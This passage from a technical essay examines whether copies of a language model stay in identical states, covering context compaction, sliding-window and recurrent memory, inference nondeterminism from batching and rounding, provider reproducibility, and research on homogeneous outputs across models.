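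Compaction must merge some contexts, because there are far fewer short summaries than long contexts. But a good summary keeps whatever seems to matter for the task, so it may preserve the differences that affect behaviour. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent also keeps a short stretch of its most recent history word for word. *RECAP* (2026) describes how each later compaction summarizes the previous summary along with what came after it, so older material has to survive several rounds. If a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each round, independently of the other rounds, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

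Compaction can also make copies less alike. CompactionRL samples its summaries, so two copies with the same context may write different ones and continue from different states. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that the length and content of summaries become less stable as contexts grow, which makes it hard to predict what an agent will lose. A copy with a slightly longer context may also reach the limit first and summarize a document that the other copy still has in full.

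How a system chooses what to keep may make its copies more or less alike. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes checking each entry in a summary and removing reasoning that neither the agent's environment nor its earlier memory supports. Copies working in the same environment would then lose some of the conclusions unique to each. But anything unique already in a copy's memory would count as support and could stay.

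### Attention limited to a window

Some models use sliding-window attention, in which each layer uses only the most recent W tokens and the software removes older keys and values from the cache. This resembles truncation, but the older text has already affected the keys and values that remain. Two copies with the same last W tokens may therefore be in different states.

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, calculate the furthest that information can travel. In one layer, it can move forward by at most W − 1 positions. The next layer can pass it on by another W − 1, so with L layers the maximum reach is

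L(W − 1)

A model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens has a reach of 131,040 tokens. If the model uses only the distances between tokens and not their absolute positions, any shared text slightly longer than its reach puts every copy in the same state. Such a model always has a synchronizing word, but it is 32 windows long, not one.

How much information travels that far is less clear. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that a model's useful reach is about one window, however many layers it has, because each layer dilutes information from distant tokens. To measure this reach, DeLise and Cromelin gave five open models a cache of 512 tokens and hid a code in a long text. At the end they asked for the code and compared the probabilities of four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Just after the code had left the cache, Meta's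 Muse Glimmer still picked it every time, Mistral 7B 97% of the time and Llama 3.1 82%. Two small Qwen models picked it 47% and 32% of the time.

In a harder test, an early instruction specified which marker would come before the code, and at least 512 tokens of filler separated the instruction from the code. When the code had also left the cache, Muse Glimmer was right 63% of the time and Mistral 40%, while the other three were close to guessing. So information can outlast a window, but much less reliably in some models than in others. The longest distance tested was about 1,800 tokens, far short of the theoretical reach, so the results do not show at what distance the information is completely lost.

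One common design choice prevents a complete reset. Transformers put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens mean little, and *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) reports that performance collapses when the window moves past them. One solution is to keep the first four tokens permanently. This is harmless if every copy starts with the same four, but if the copies start with different ones, that difference never goes away.

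The other choice combines window layers with full-attention layers. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), the first layer uses full attention, and so does one layer after every three window layers. Every window layer therefore receives input that already contains information from the whole text. Muse Glimmer normally has a similar 3-to-1 mixture, though DeLise and Cromelin limited the caches of all its layers for their tests. A model of this kind has no synchronizing word as long as its full-attention layers keep everything.

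Even where a reset is possible, a conversation may never provide one, because the model's own output takes up part of the window. If users write 200 tokens for every 300 that the model writes, the model wrote 60% of the recent text. Copies that write different replies keep adding differences to their windows, however similar the users' messages are. A shared document longer than the model's full reach, with no replies in between, would remove those differences along with everything older.

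### Recurrent models

A recurrent model does not store every token. It has a state of fixed size and updates it as it reads, so its memory does not grow with the text. State-space models, of which the best known is Mamba, belong to this type. In its simplest form, the state is a single number h, and the rule is

h(t) = a h(t − 1) + b x(t)

where x(t) is the input at step t, and a and b are fixed numbers. If two copies receive the same inputs, subtracting one equation from the other removes b x(t). The difference between their states is therefore multiplied by a at each step, and after t steps it is aᵗ times what it was.

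| a | Difference left after 50 steps | Steps until 0.5% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | about 50 |
| 0.99 | 61% | about 530 |
| 0.999 | 95% | about 5,300 |
| 1 or −1 | 100% | never |

With a = −1, the difference changes sign at every step but keeps its size. With a between 0 and 1, it shrinks whatever the inputs are, even without the changing inputs that Ashby required. In exact arithmetic, the difference never reaches zero, but rounding can eventually make the two states equal.

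In Mamba, the factor a depends on the current token, so some tokens erase much more than others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that if all the factors lie between 0 and 1, a token's influence within a layer falls at least exponentially with distance, at a rate that depends on the largest factor. They also tested models that classify images by reading them as 1,024 tokens. Adding noise to the last 32 tokens cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, but adding it to the first 32 cut it only to 66%. A transformer's accuracy fell from 58% to 54% with noise in the last 32 tokens and to 45% with noise in the first 32, so it depended more on the start than on the end.

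But a recurrent model can also stay influenced by its start for too long. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that a Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens still depended heavily on the first tokens after 8,192 tokens. This is compatible with the theorem, because influence fades extremely slowly when the factor is very close to 1. The dependence went away after a little extra training in which the model began each text with the state left over from another one. So how quickly such a model forgets depends on its training as well as its equations.

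### The echo state property

Researchers on recurrent networks have a version of the law of experience called the echo state property, which goes back to work by Herbert Jaeger. A network has this property if the history of its inputs alone determines its present state. *Learn to Synchronize, Synchronize to Learn* (2020) defines the property for inputs that stretch back for ever, and requires any two sequences of states compatible with the same inputs to be identical at every step. The simple rule above has this property for bounded states if a lies strictly between −1 and 1, since any difference in the distant past has had unlimited time to shrink.

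The echo state property is a stronger condition than having a synchronizing word. An automaton is synchronizing if at least one input sequence merges all its states, but in a network with the echo state property, the effect of the starting state fades under every allowed input. This may take a while, so engineers often run such a network for a "burn-in" period before they use its output.

Some tasks require a network that doesn't forget how it started. Suppose a network has to add up a stream of whole numbers and report the remainder when the total is divided by N. Two networks that start with different remainders must give different answers forever. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) counts how many stable responses a network can have to the same inputs, and this task needs N of them. The number can depend on the inputs, so the same network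 may forget its start under some inputs and settle into one of two lasting responses under others.

The simplest case is parity, tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A single number h can do this if every 1 changes h to 1 − h and every 0 leaves it unchanged. The factor a is then −1 for a 1, and the result is a permutation automaton with two states. In larger networks, a is a matrix, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it multiplies differences in particular directions. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved that a linear recurrent network of finite precision cannot track parity over arbitrarily long texts if its eigenvalues are all real and nonnegative. On a long run of ones, its state either settles to a fixed value or grows without limit, and rounding eventually makes odd and even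 counts indistinguishable.

Allowing eigenvalues down to −1 removes the obstacle. Grazzi and colleagues proved that products of suitable matrices with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 let a network imitate any finite automaton. They trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that they performed about as well on ordinary text as the unmodified models. The change makes models better at tracking things that depend on the whole past, such as the position in a chess game, but it also lets differences between copies last indefinitely.

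### What recent hybrids do

Many models from 2025 and 2026 combine recurrent layers with full attention. *Kimi Linear* (2025) describes one that needs up to 75% less key-value cache than a model with full attention throughout. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 uses full attention in a quarter of its layers. The rest use a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet, whose states are tables of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text is.

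At each token, Gated DeltaNet multiplies its whole state by a number α between 0 and 1. It also multiplies whatever it has stored under the current token's key by 1 − β, where β is normally between 0 and 1. If two copies of such a layer receive the same inputs, a difference between their states therefore shrinks in every direction, and fastest in the direction of the current key. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) notes that allowing β up to 2 makes negative eigenvalues possible. Differences would still shrink as long as α stayed well below 1. The paper's own design could in theory learn negative eigenvalues, but it did not do so in training.

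*Mamba-3* (2026) instead uses complex numbers, which let a layer rotate its state as well as shrink it. A pure rotation changes the direction of the difference between two states but not its size. Earlier designers dropped complex numbers because they did not help with ordinary text, and Mamba-3 brought them back to improve state tracking.

None of this lets a hybrid forget its start completely, because its full-attention layers still keep every token. They can also pass old information up to recurrent layers that had lost it. By contrast, a purely recurrent model running on a computer has only finitely many possible states, so it is a finite automaton. In principle, the pair test would show whether it has a synchronizing word. But a single table of 128 by 128 numbers, at 16 bits each, has 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ possible values, far too many to test.

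### Memory that outlives a session

If an agent saves notes to a file, its state includes both the file and its context. A new conversation clears only the context, and the software can then load the notes into the new conversation. *Prune the Summary* mentions two recent designs of this general kind. In one, an agent can retrieve material it had removed from its context. In the other, the agent builds up a playbook of advice from its results on earlier tasks. The weights stay the same in both, so all the copies still have the same table, but their stored text can differ.

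If an agent only adds to its memory, no shared input can merge two different memories, for the same reason that none can merge two full contexts. If it can rewrite or delete its notes, old differences may disappear, but this isn't guaranteed. A playbook may also depend on the order of the tasks, so two copies that do the same tasks in different orders can end up with different advice.

Differences in memory are easy to miss because software often loads only the notes that seem relevant to the current request. Two copies may behave alike for months until a request brings up a note that only one of them has. To return them to the same state, an operator has to delete or replace the stored files as well as start a new conversation. If all the copies read and write one shared store, they always have the same notes available, although each may load different ones. But each copy can then affect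 the others through the notes it writes, so they are no longer the separate machines that Ashby's law describes.

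## Do identical requests get identical answers?

Suppose a thousand people send the same prompt to copies of one model, each in a new conversation. The temperature is zero, so every copy picks the most likely next token. The copies have the same weights and start in the same state, so by Ashby's theorem they should all give the same answer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, collected 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different answers. The most common answer came back 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

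All the answers had the same first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but the copies now had different contexts, and the answers in the larger group diverged further. Variety had risen from 1 to 80, so at least one of Ashby's assumptions must have failed.

### Rounding and the order of addition

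Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so they have to round. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

| Order | First sum | Rounded | Second sum | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,000 + 4) + 4 | 1,004 | 1,000 | 1,004 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 + (4 + 4) | 8 | 8 | 1,008 | 1,010 |

The same thing happens in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, the numbers that BF16 can store are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to about 1.0078. If the small numbers are instead added to 1 one at a time, each is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 both times.

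A model adds up thousands of products to compute a single number in a layer, and each layer's results feed into the next. Small rounding differences can therefore affect the probabilities of the next token.

### Why other people's requests matter

Thinking Machines Lab showed that timing differences between the cores of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, do not cause the varying answers. A common explanation had been that a GPU's many cores work at once and the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Some GPU operations do depend on this, but a language model normally uses none of them when it generates text. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same bits every time.

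The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch because this is faster. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, use different methods for different batch sizes. A large batch has enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so a kernel may split each sum among several cores and add the partial totals at the end. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding.

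The server as a whole is still determinate. If it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would produce the same answers. But a user cannot see or control what other people are sending, so differences in the answers look like chance. Of Ashby's assumptions, the last one fails, that nothing else acts on the machines.

Other details of scheduling have similar effects. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, a popular program for serving models, in its default mode. When they changed the batch, all the scores stayed the same to the last bit in only 177 of 296 comparisons. When one copy wrote a text and another read it, their scores for each next token matched in only 53 of 384 cases. Two copies with the same context can therefore have slightly different key-value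 caches, depending on whether they wrote the text or read it, so the cache does add something to the state beyond the context, though only in the last few digits.

### One token is enough

Most rounding differences don't change the text, because the most likely token usually has a clear lead. They can change it when two tokens have similar probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Given the same text on a different set-up, the model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote a different word. Rounding had removed a lead of almost six percentage points, which suggests that the probabilities don't always have to be very close for the word to change.

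Once two answers differ by a token, their contexts differ too, and adding the same text to both can't make them equal again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again in changing batches. Each answer was 512 tokens long. In the 80 requests they plotted, the two answers commonly matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately. They may still have agreed in meaning, since two texts can make the same point in different words.

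Longer answers give two copies more chances to diverge. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of separating them, their texts would still match 61% of the time after 500 tokens, but only about 0.005% of the time after 10,000. Reasoning models are therefore the most affected, because they write out long workings before they answer.

Yuan and colleagues measured this at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One of the models they tested, a small reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gave answers that diverged on over 90% of the MATH500 mathematics problems in BF16, but on only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

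The differences also affected its scores. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens on average. Both figures fell to zero with 32-bit numbers. For two models that do not write out long reasoning, accuracy in BF16 varied by less than two points and answer length varied by about 120 to 210 tokens.

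The nine-point difference amounts to fewer than three of the 30 problems. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. When Yuan and colleagues let the model choose its tokens partly at random and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the standard deviation in accuracy between set-ups fell below 0.4 points. So there is little sign that the model is better at mathematics on some set-ups than on others. Rounding mostly changes which line of reasoning the model follows in a single attempt, and some of these lead to a wrong answer.

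### Forcing copies to agree

Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property known as batch invariance. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, though. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels, 55 with the new ones, and 42 when the new ones included an improved attention kernel.

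Operators can now turn on a similar mode in vLLM and in SGLang, another serving program. Neither uses it by default, and *Batch Invariance* still labels vLLM's version a beta. *Deterministic Inference* says SGLang's version also works above temperature zero. Every request uses the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices, unless the user sets a different one.

One request for a repeatable answer can slow down everyone who shares the server. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed to about 415. They suggest this may be why operators use deterministic modes mainly for debugging and verification. Their system generates text in the ordinary way, then recalculates it in groups of fixed size and redoes any part that doesn't match. More than half of the requests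 needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding batches to a fixed size so that the ordinary kernels keep the same order of addition.

Batch-invariant modes don't yet work equally well for every model. In Qin and colleagues' tests, vLLM's mode passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, both vLLM's mode and SGLang's produced some mismatched scores in every kind of test, though a mismatch in the last digit doesn't necessarily change the output text. Qin and colleagues also wrote their own serving program, with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and caching cannot affect the scores. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

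Those proofs apply to one fixed platform. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU, and proposes kernels that would give the same bits on all of them. Without such kernels, a company with two types of GPU could have two groups of copies whose answers match within each group but differ between them.

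### What providers offer

People who use a model through a company's servers cannot choose its kernels, and the companies don't promise identical answers. Anthropic tells programmers that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a seed, which the system makes its "best effort" to follow, and a fingerprint that identifies the server configuration. OpenAI may change that configuration a few times a year. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says answers may vary even when both match. Cohere warns that model updates may invalidate a seed.

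Some newer models do not accept a temperature of zero. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can also reject requests that set a temperature. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, posted an error message showing that GPT-5 nano accepted only a temperature of 1. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the Feynman experiment on such models.

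### Copies that share only a name

The copies discussed so far have all had the same weights, but two servers that offer a model under the same name may use different ones. Operators often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. SGLang's *DeepSeek-V3.1* lists versions of that model in formats from 16 bits down to 4, with different hardware for each. AMD's *vLLM V1 performance optimization* (2026) recommends 8-bit or 4-bit formats, which cut memory use by a factor of two to four "with minimal accuracy loss". But two versions can have the same accuracy and get different questions wrong. In Ashby's terms, the two versions have different tables, so they could separate even if every calculation were exact.

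A company can also change which model a name refers to. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company did this with "chat-latest" on November 24 and will keep doing so regularly. A dated name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, is more specific but works only until the company retires that version. Anthropic scheduled this one's retirement for November 30, 2026.

A conversation's context may change when it moves between models. For example, when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's software removes the reasoning that Fable wrote. Opus therefore has different weights and a different record of the conversation.

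A change in default settings can affect every copy of a model, even if the weights stay the same. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes weeks of complaints that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse. Anthropic denied making any changes to free up computing power for other projects. When it released Opus 4.7, it changed the default amount of reasoning in its programming tool, Claude Code. Two users could thus send the same request to the same model and get different amounts of reasoning because one had an older default.

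### Three faults at Anthropic

When users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that nothing had changed. He described tens of thousands of identical servers, all running the same software and loading the same model file. The software developer Simon Willison posted the reply on his blog.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a more varied system. The company was running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It aimed for answers of equal quality on all three, a weaker goal than identical answers. In August and early September, three overlapping faults caused it to miss even this goal.

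The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer contexts. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

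The second fault was a configuration error on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault grew out of a rounding problem. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so the most likely token could differ between steps. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they thought they had fixed the cause. This exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. How busy a server was could therefore affect whether a copy worked properly, as well as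 how it rounded. Anthropic switched to an exact method.

Comparing the model files on two servers would not have revealed the second or third fault, because both were in the software that runs the model. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

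### What "identical copy" can mean

Qin and colleagues give the strictest definition. It requires the same weights and number formats, and the same hardware and software wherever these affect the results. Two requests with the same prompt and random seed must then produce the same scores, bit for bit, and so the same tokens for as long as both run. Copies that meet this definition behave in line with Ashby's theorem. An operator can get close to meeting it with the right software and one type of hardware, with some loss of speed.

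Copies that share their weights but run on ordinary servers assign nearly the same probabilities to the next token when given the same context. Small rounding differences may still make their texts diverge wherever two tokens are almost equally likely. This may be a serious obstacle for an investigator trying to reproduce exactly what one copy did. It matters much less for finding out whether the copies tend to make the same mistakes, because rounding does not change what they have learned.

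Two copies that share only a product name may have different weights, settings or server faults. Users usually can't check for these differences, so they can find out how alike the copies are only by comparing many answers.

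## Does random sampling keep copies apart?

Rounding can separate copies even when they always choose the most likely token. Most services also choose tokens partly at random, which usually separates copies much sooner. The timing depends on whether each copy draws its own random numbers or they all share the same ones. Copies that write different words may still express the same idea, so exact wording is a poor measure of how differently they behave.

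### Sampling and temperature

A language model gives each possible next token a score. If token i has the score zᵢ, the software gives it the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Lowering T moves probability towards the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose that only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Chance that two copies match |
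|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 77% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 39% |

The last column assumes that the two copies draw their tokens independently. Both pick token i with probability pᵢ², so the chance of a match is the sum of these squares. Many services also use top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens. With p = 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of 90%. At temperature 1, that would exclude the third token here.

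Real models are often almost certain of the next token, so their copies match more often than this. Suppose two copies pick the same token 98% of the time. The probability that their texts are still identical is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, after 100 tokens and about 0.00004 after 500. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs, and only about 20 of those pairs would still match after 500 tokens.

### Sharing the random numbers

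To pick a token, the software can lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generate a random number in that range and take the token at that point. If all the copies use the same seed, the random numbers are one more shared input, and Ashby's theorem applies again. Copies that are in the same state then stay in the same state at any temperature, if their arithmetic is identical.

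Shared random numbers also make copies match more often when their probabilities differ slightly. Suppose one copy gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.40, while another gives them 0.61 and 0.39. Independent draws match about 52% of the time. If both copies use the same random number, they differ only when it falls between 0.60 and 0.61, so they match 99% of the time. Mathematicians call this a coupling, which links the two draws but leaves each copy's probabilities unchanged.

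The line method can fail badly when there are many tokens. Suppose one copy is equally likely to pick any of tokens 1 to 100, and the other any of tokens 2 to 101. The two distributions are almost the same, but the copies never match, because any random number that gives the first copy token 5 gives the second copy token 6, and so on along the line.

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, studied a method that avoids this problem, although neither copy knows the other's probabilities. Both copies use the same random number Eᵢ for token i, drawn from an exponential distribution. One copy divides each Eᵢ by its own probability pᵢ, the other divides it by qᵢ, and each picks the token with the smallest result. Let

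d = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

be the distance between the two distributions. The probability that the copies pick different tokens is then at most

2d / (1 + d)

To see why, note that both copies pick token i if, for every other token j, the ratio Eⱼ/Eᵢ is larger than both pⱼ/pᵢ and qⱼ/qᵢ. For exponential random numbers, the probability of this is

1 / Σⱼ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ) ≥ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) / (1 + d)

The inequality holds because the larger of pⱼ and qⱼ sums to 1 + d over all tokens, and the smaller sums to 1 − d. The copies therefore match with a probability of at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). In the example with 100 tokens, d is 0.01 and the copies match 98% of the time instead of never. No coupling can make them match more than 99% of the time.

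This is useful in speculative decoding, where a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. With the usual coupling, updating the small model also changes the text that the large model produces from a given seed. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that under the method of Daliri and colleagues, the output depends only on the random numbers, the context and the large model's weights. Two copies with different drafting models can therefore still write the same text.

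If two copies keep their entire contexts, shared random numbers cannot remove a difference that is already there. But if the software keeps only the last K tokens, K matching tokens in a row would put both copies in the same state. If each token had a constant 98% chance of matching, this would take about 330 tokens on average for K = 100 and about 30 billion for K = 1,000. The actual wait might be shorter, since each match makes the contexts more alike.

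### Coupling from the past

Statisticians use shared random numbers to merge copies on purpose. They often need a random state from the long-run distribution of a Markov chain, a machine whose next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. It is hard to know how long the chain must run before its starting state stops mattering. Propp and Wilson (1996), in *Exact sampling with coupled Markov chains and applications to statistical mechanics*, solved this by starting a copy in every state and giving all the copies the same random numbers.

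One example is a chain with two states, A and B. From A, it stays at A if a coin lands heads and goes to B if it lands tails. From B, it always goes to A. In the long run, the chain spends two thirds of its time at A. If one copy starts in each state and both use the same coin tosses, heads brings both to A and tails makes them swap places. In automata theory, heads is called a synchronizing letter and tails a permutation.

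Stopping as soon as the copies merge and using that state as the sample would be a mistake, because they always merge at A and the sample would never be B. Ulm University's *Propp-Wilson Algorithm; Coupling from the Past* explains more generally that the state at the moment of merging need not follow the long-run distribution.

Propp and Wilson's method instead fixes the end time and moves the start back. It starts copies in every state one step before time 0, then two steps before, then four, reusing the tosses already drawn. Once every copy is in the same state at time 0, that state is the sample. A chain that had run forever would have been in one of the starting states, so the same tosses would have taken it to that state too. In the example, the sample is A if an even number of tails followed the last heads, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. *Perfect Sampling* (2024), a review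 of such methods, notes that they give exact samples after a finite number of steps.

All the copies agree at time 0, but nobody can tell whether they agree on A or on B without knowing the tosses. Copies that share a seed can behave identically and still be unpredictable as a group.

### When each copy has its own chance

If each copy makes its own random choices, shared inputs may not be able to guarantee that all the copies reach the same state. *Infinite Synchronizing Words for Probabilistic Automata (Erratum)* (Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi, 2012) therefore considers infinite sequences of inputs and the probability of the most likely state after each step. In a strongly synchronizing sequence, this probability approaches 1. In a weakly synchronizing sequence, it keeps coming arbitrarily close to 1 but may fall in between.

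For example, suppose an input sends a copy to a resting state with probability ½ and otherwise leaves it where it is. After n such inputs, the probability that a given copy has not reached the resting state is ½ⁿ. This approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite word is certain to synchronize the copies.

Suppose an input makes every copy toss its own coin and go to one state for heads and another for tails. After one step, every copy has the same distribution of states, whatever its starting state was, so its current state carries no information about the start. But two copies are still in different states half the time. The input is not even weakly synchronizing, because the most likely state never has a probability above ½. When copies of a determinate machine lose all information about their starting states, they must be in the same state, whereas the distributions of probabilistic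 copies can converge while their states stay different.

A language model with a limited context behaves like the coin. Once shared text fills the context, all the copies have the same probabilities for the next token, but their independent draws can separate them again.

The pair test is quick for deterministic machines, but some versions of the question for probabilistic machines are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. *Robust Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2014) also considers controllers that react to the states a machine has visited instead of fixing every input in advance. In its example, a program controlling a group of robots might have to make them meet once, meet infinitely often, or eventually stay together forever.

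### Different words, similar answers

Copies of a language model draw from the same distribution even when they use independent random numbers. If most of the probability is on different ways to express one idea, most of the copies will express that idea in different words.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how varied models' answers are. From WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, they gathered 26,070 queries with many possible good answers, such as requests for mottos, metaphors and product descriptions. They used 100 of these queries to test more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

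To compare two answers, Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. They took the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This cosine similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a query was above 0.8. For answers to different queries, it was between 0.1 and 0.2.

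More randomness made only a limited difference. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p sampling, which drops any token whose probability is too far below that of the most likely one. This produced fewer near-duplicates, but 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a set of iPhone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". For each query, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar of the 25 models' 1,250 answers, which came from about eight models on average. The experiment did not establish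 why separate models resemble one another.

### Do similarity scores exaggerate?

Two answers to the same query share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. Almost any set of answers to one query therefore looks uniform when compared with answers to unrelated queries. Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

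Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured a stricter baseline. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same query. They identified these pairs once by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas and once by clustering the embeddings.

| Pairs of answers to the same query | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
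|---|---|---|
| All pairs, with min-p sampling (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to the clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to Claude's labels | 54% | 20% |

So a metaphor about a river and another about a thief may have a similarity above 0.8. The objection is right about the size of the effect but does not explain the whole effect, since ordinary pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also compare the figure of eight models with two extremes. The 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 models if the models were impossible to tell apart, and from one if they had nothing in common.

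Labeling answers by their ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50 times for a metaphor about time. In 80.5% of the answers, time was a river. Some answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, 85% used the river, so two of these picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time. Two answers would rarely match word for word for even a few hundred tokens.

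Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90% of the older models' answers and weaving in only 3.3%, along with many other rare images. Each model's answers about time were also more alike than its answers about any of the 11 other topics tested, which made time a favourable example. But the average similarity within a model across all 12 topics was still 0.805, so the newer models were no more varied by this measure.

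Nobody yet knows whether people would give more varied answers. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The lack of human data matters for claims about human creativity, but less for whether copies resemble one another, since the labels show that resemblance directly for at least one prompt.

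### Why training narrows the range

A base model has learned to predict text from a large collection of human writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and training on human preferences between answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer familiar text, and that this typicality bias makes the model concentrate on its most typical answers.

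Suppose that the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

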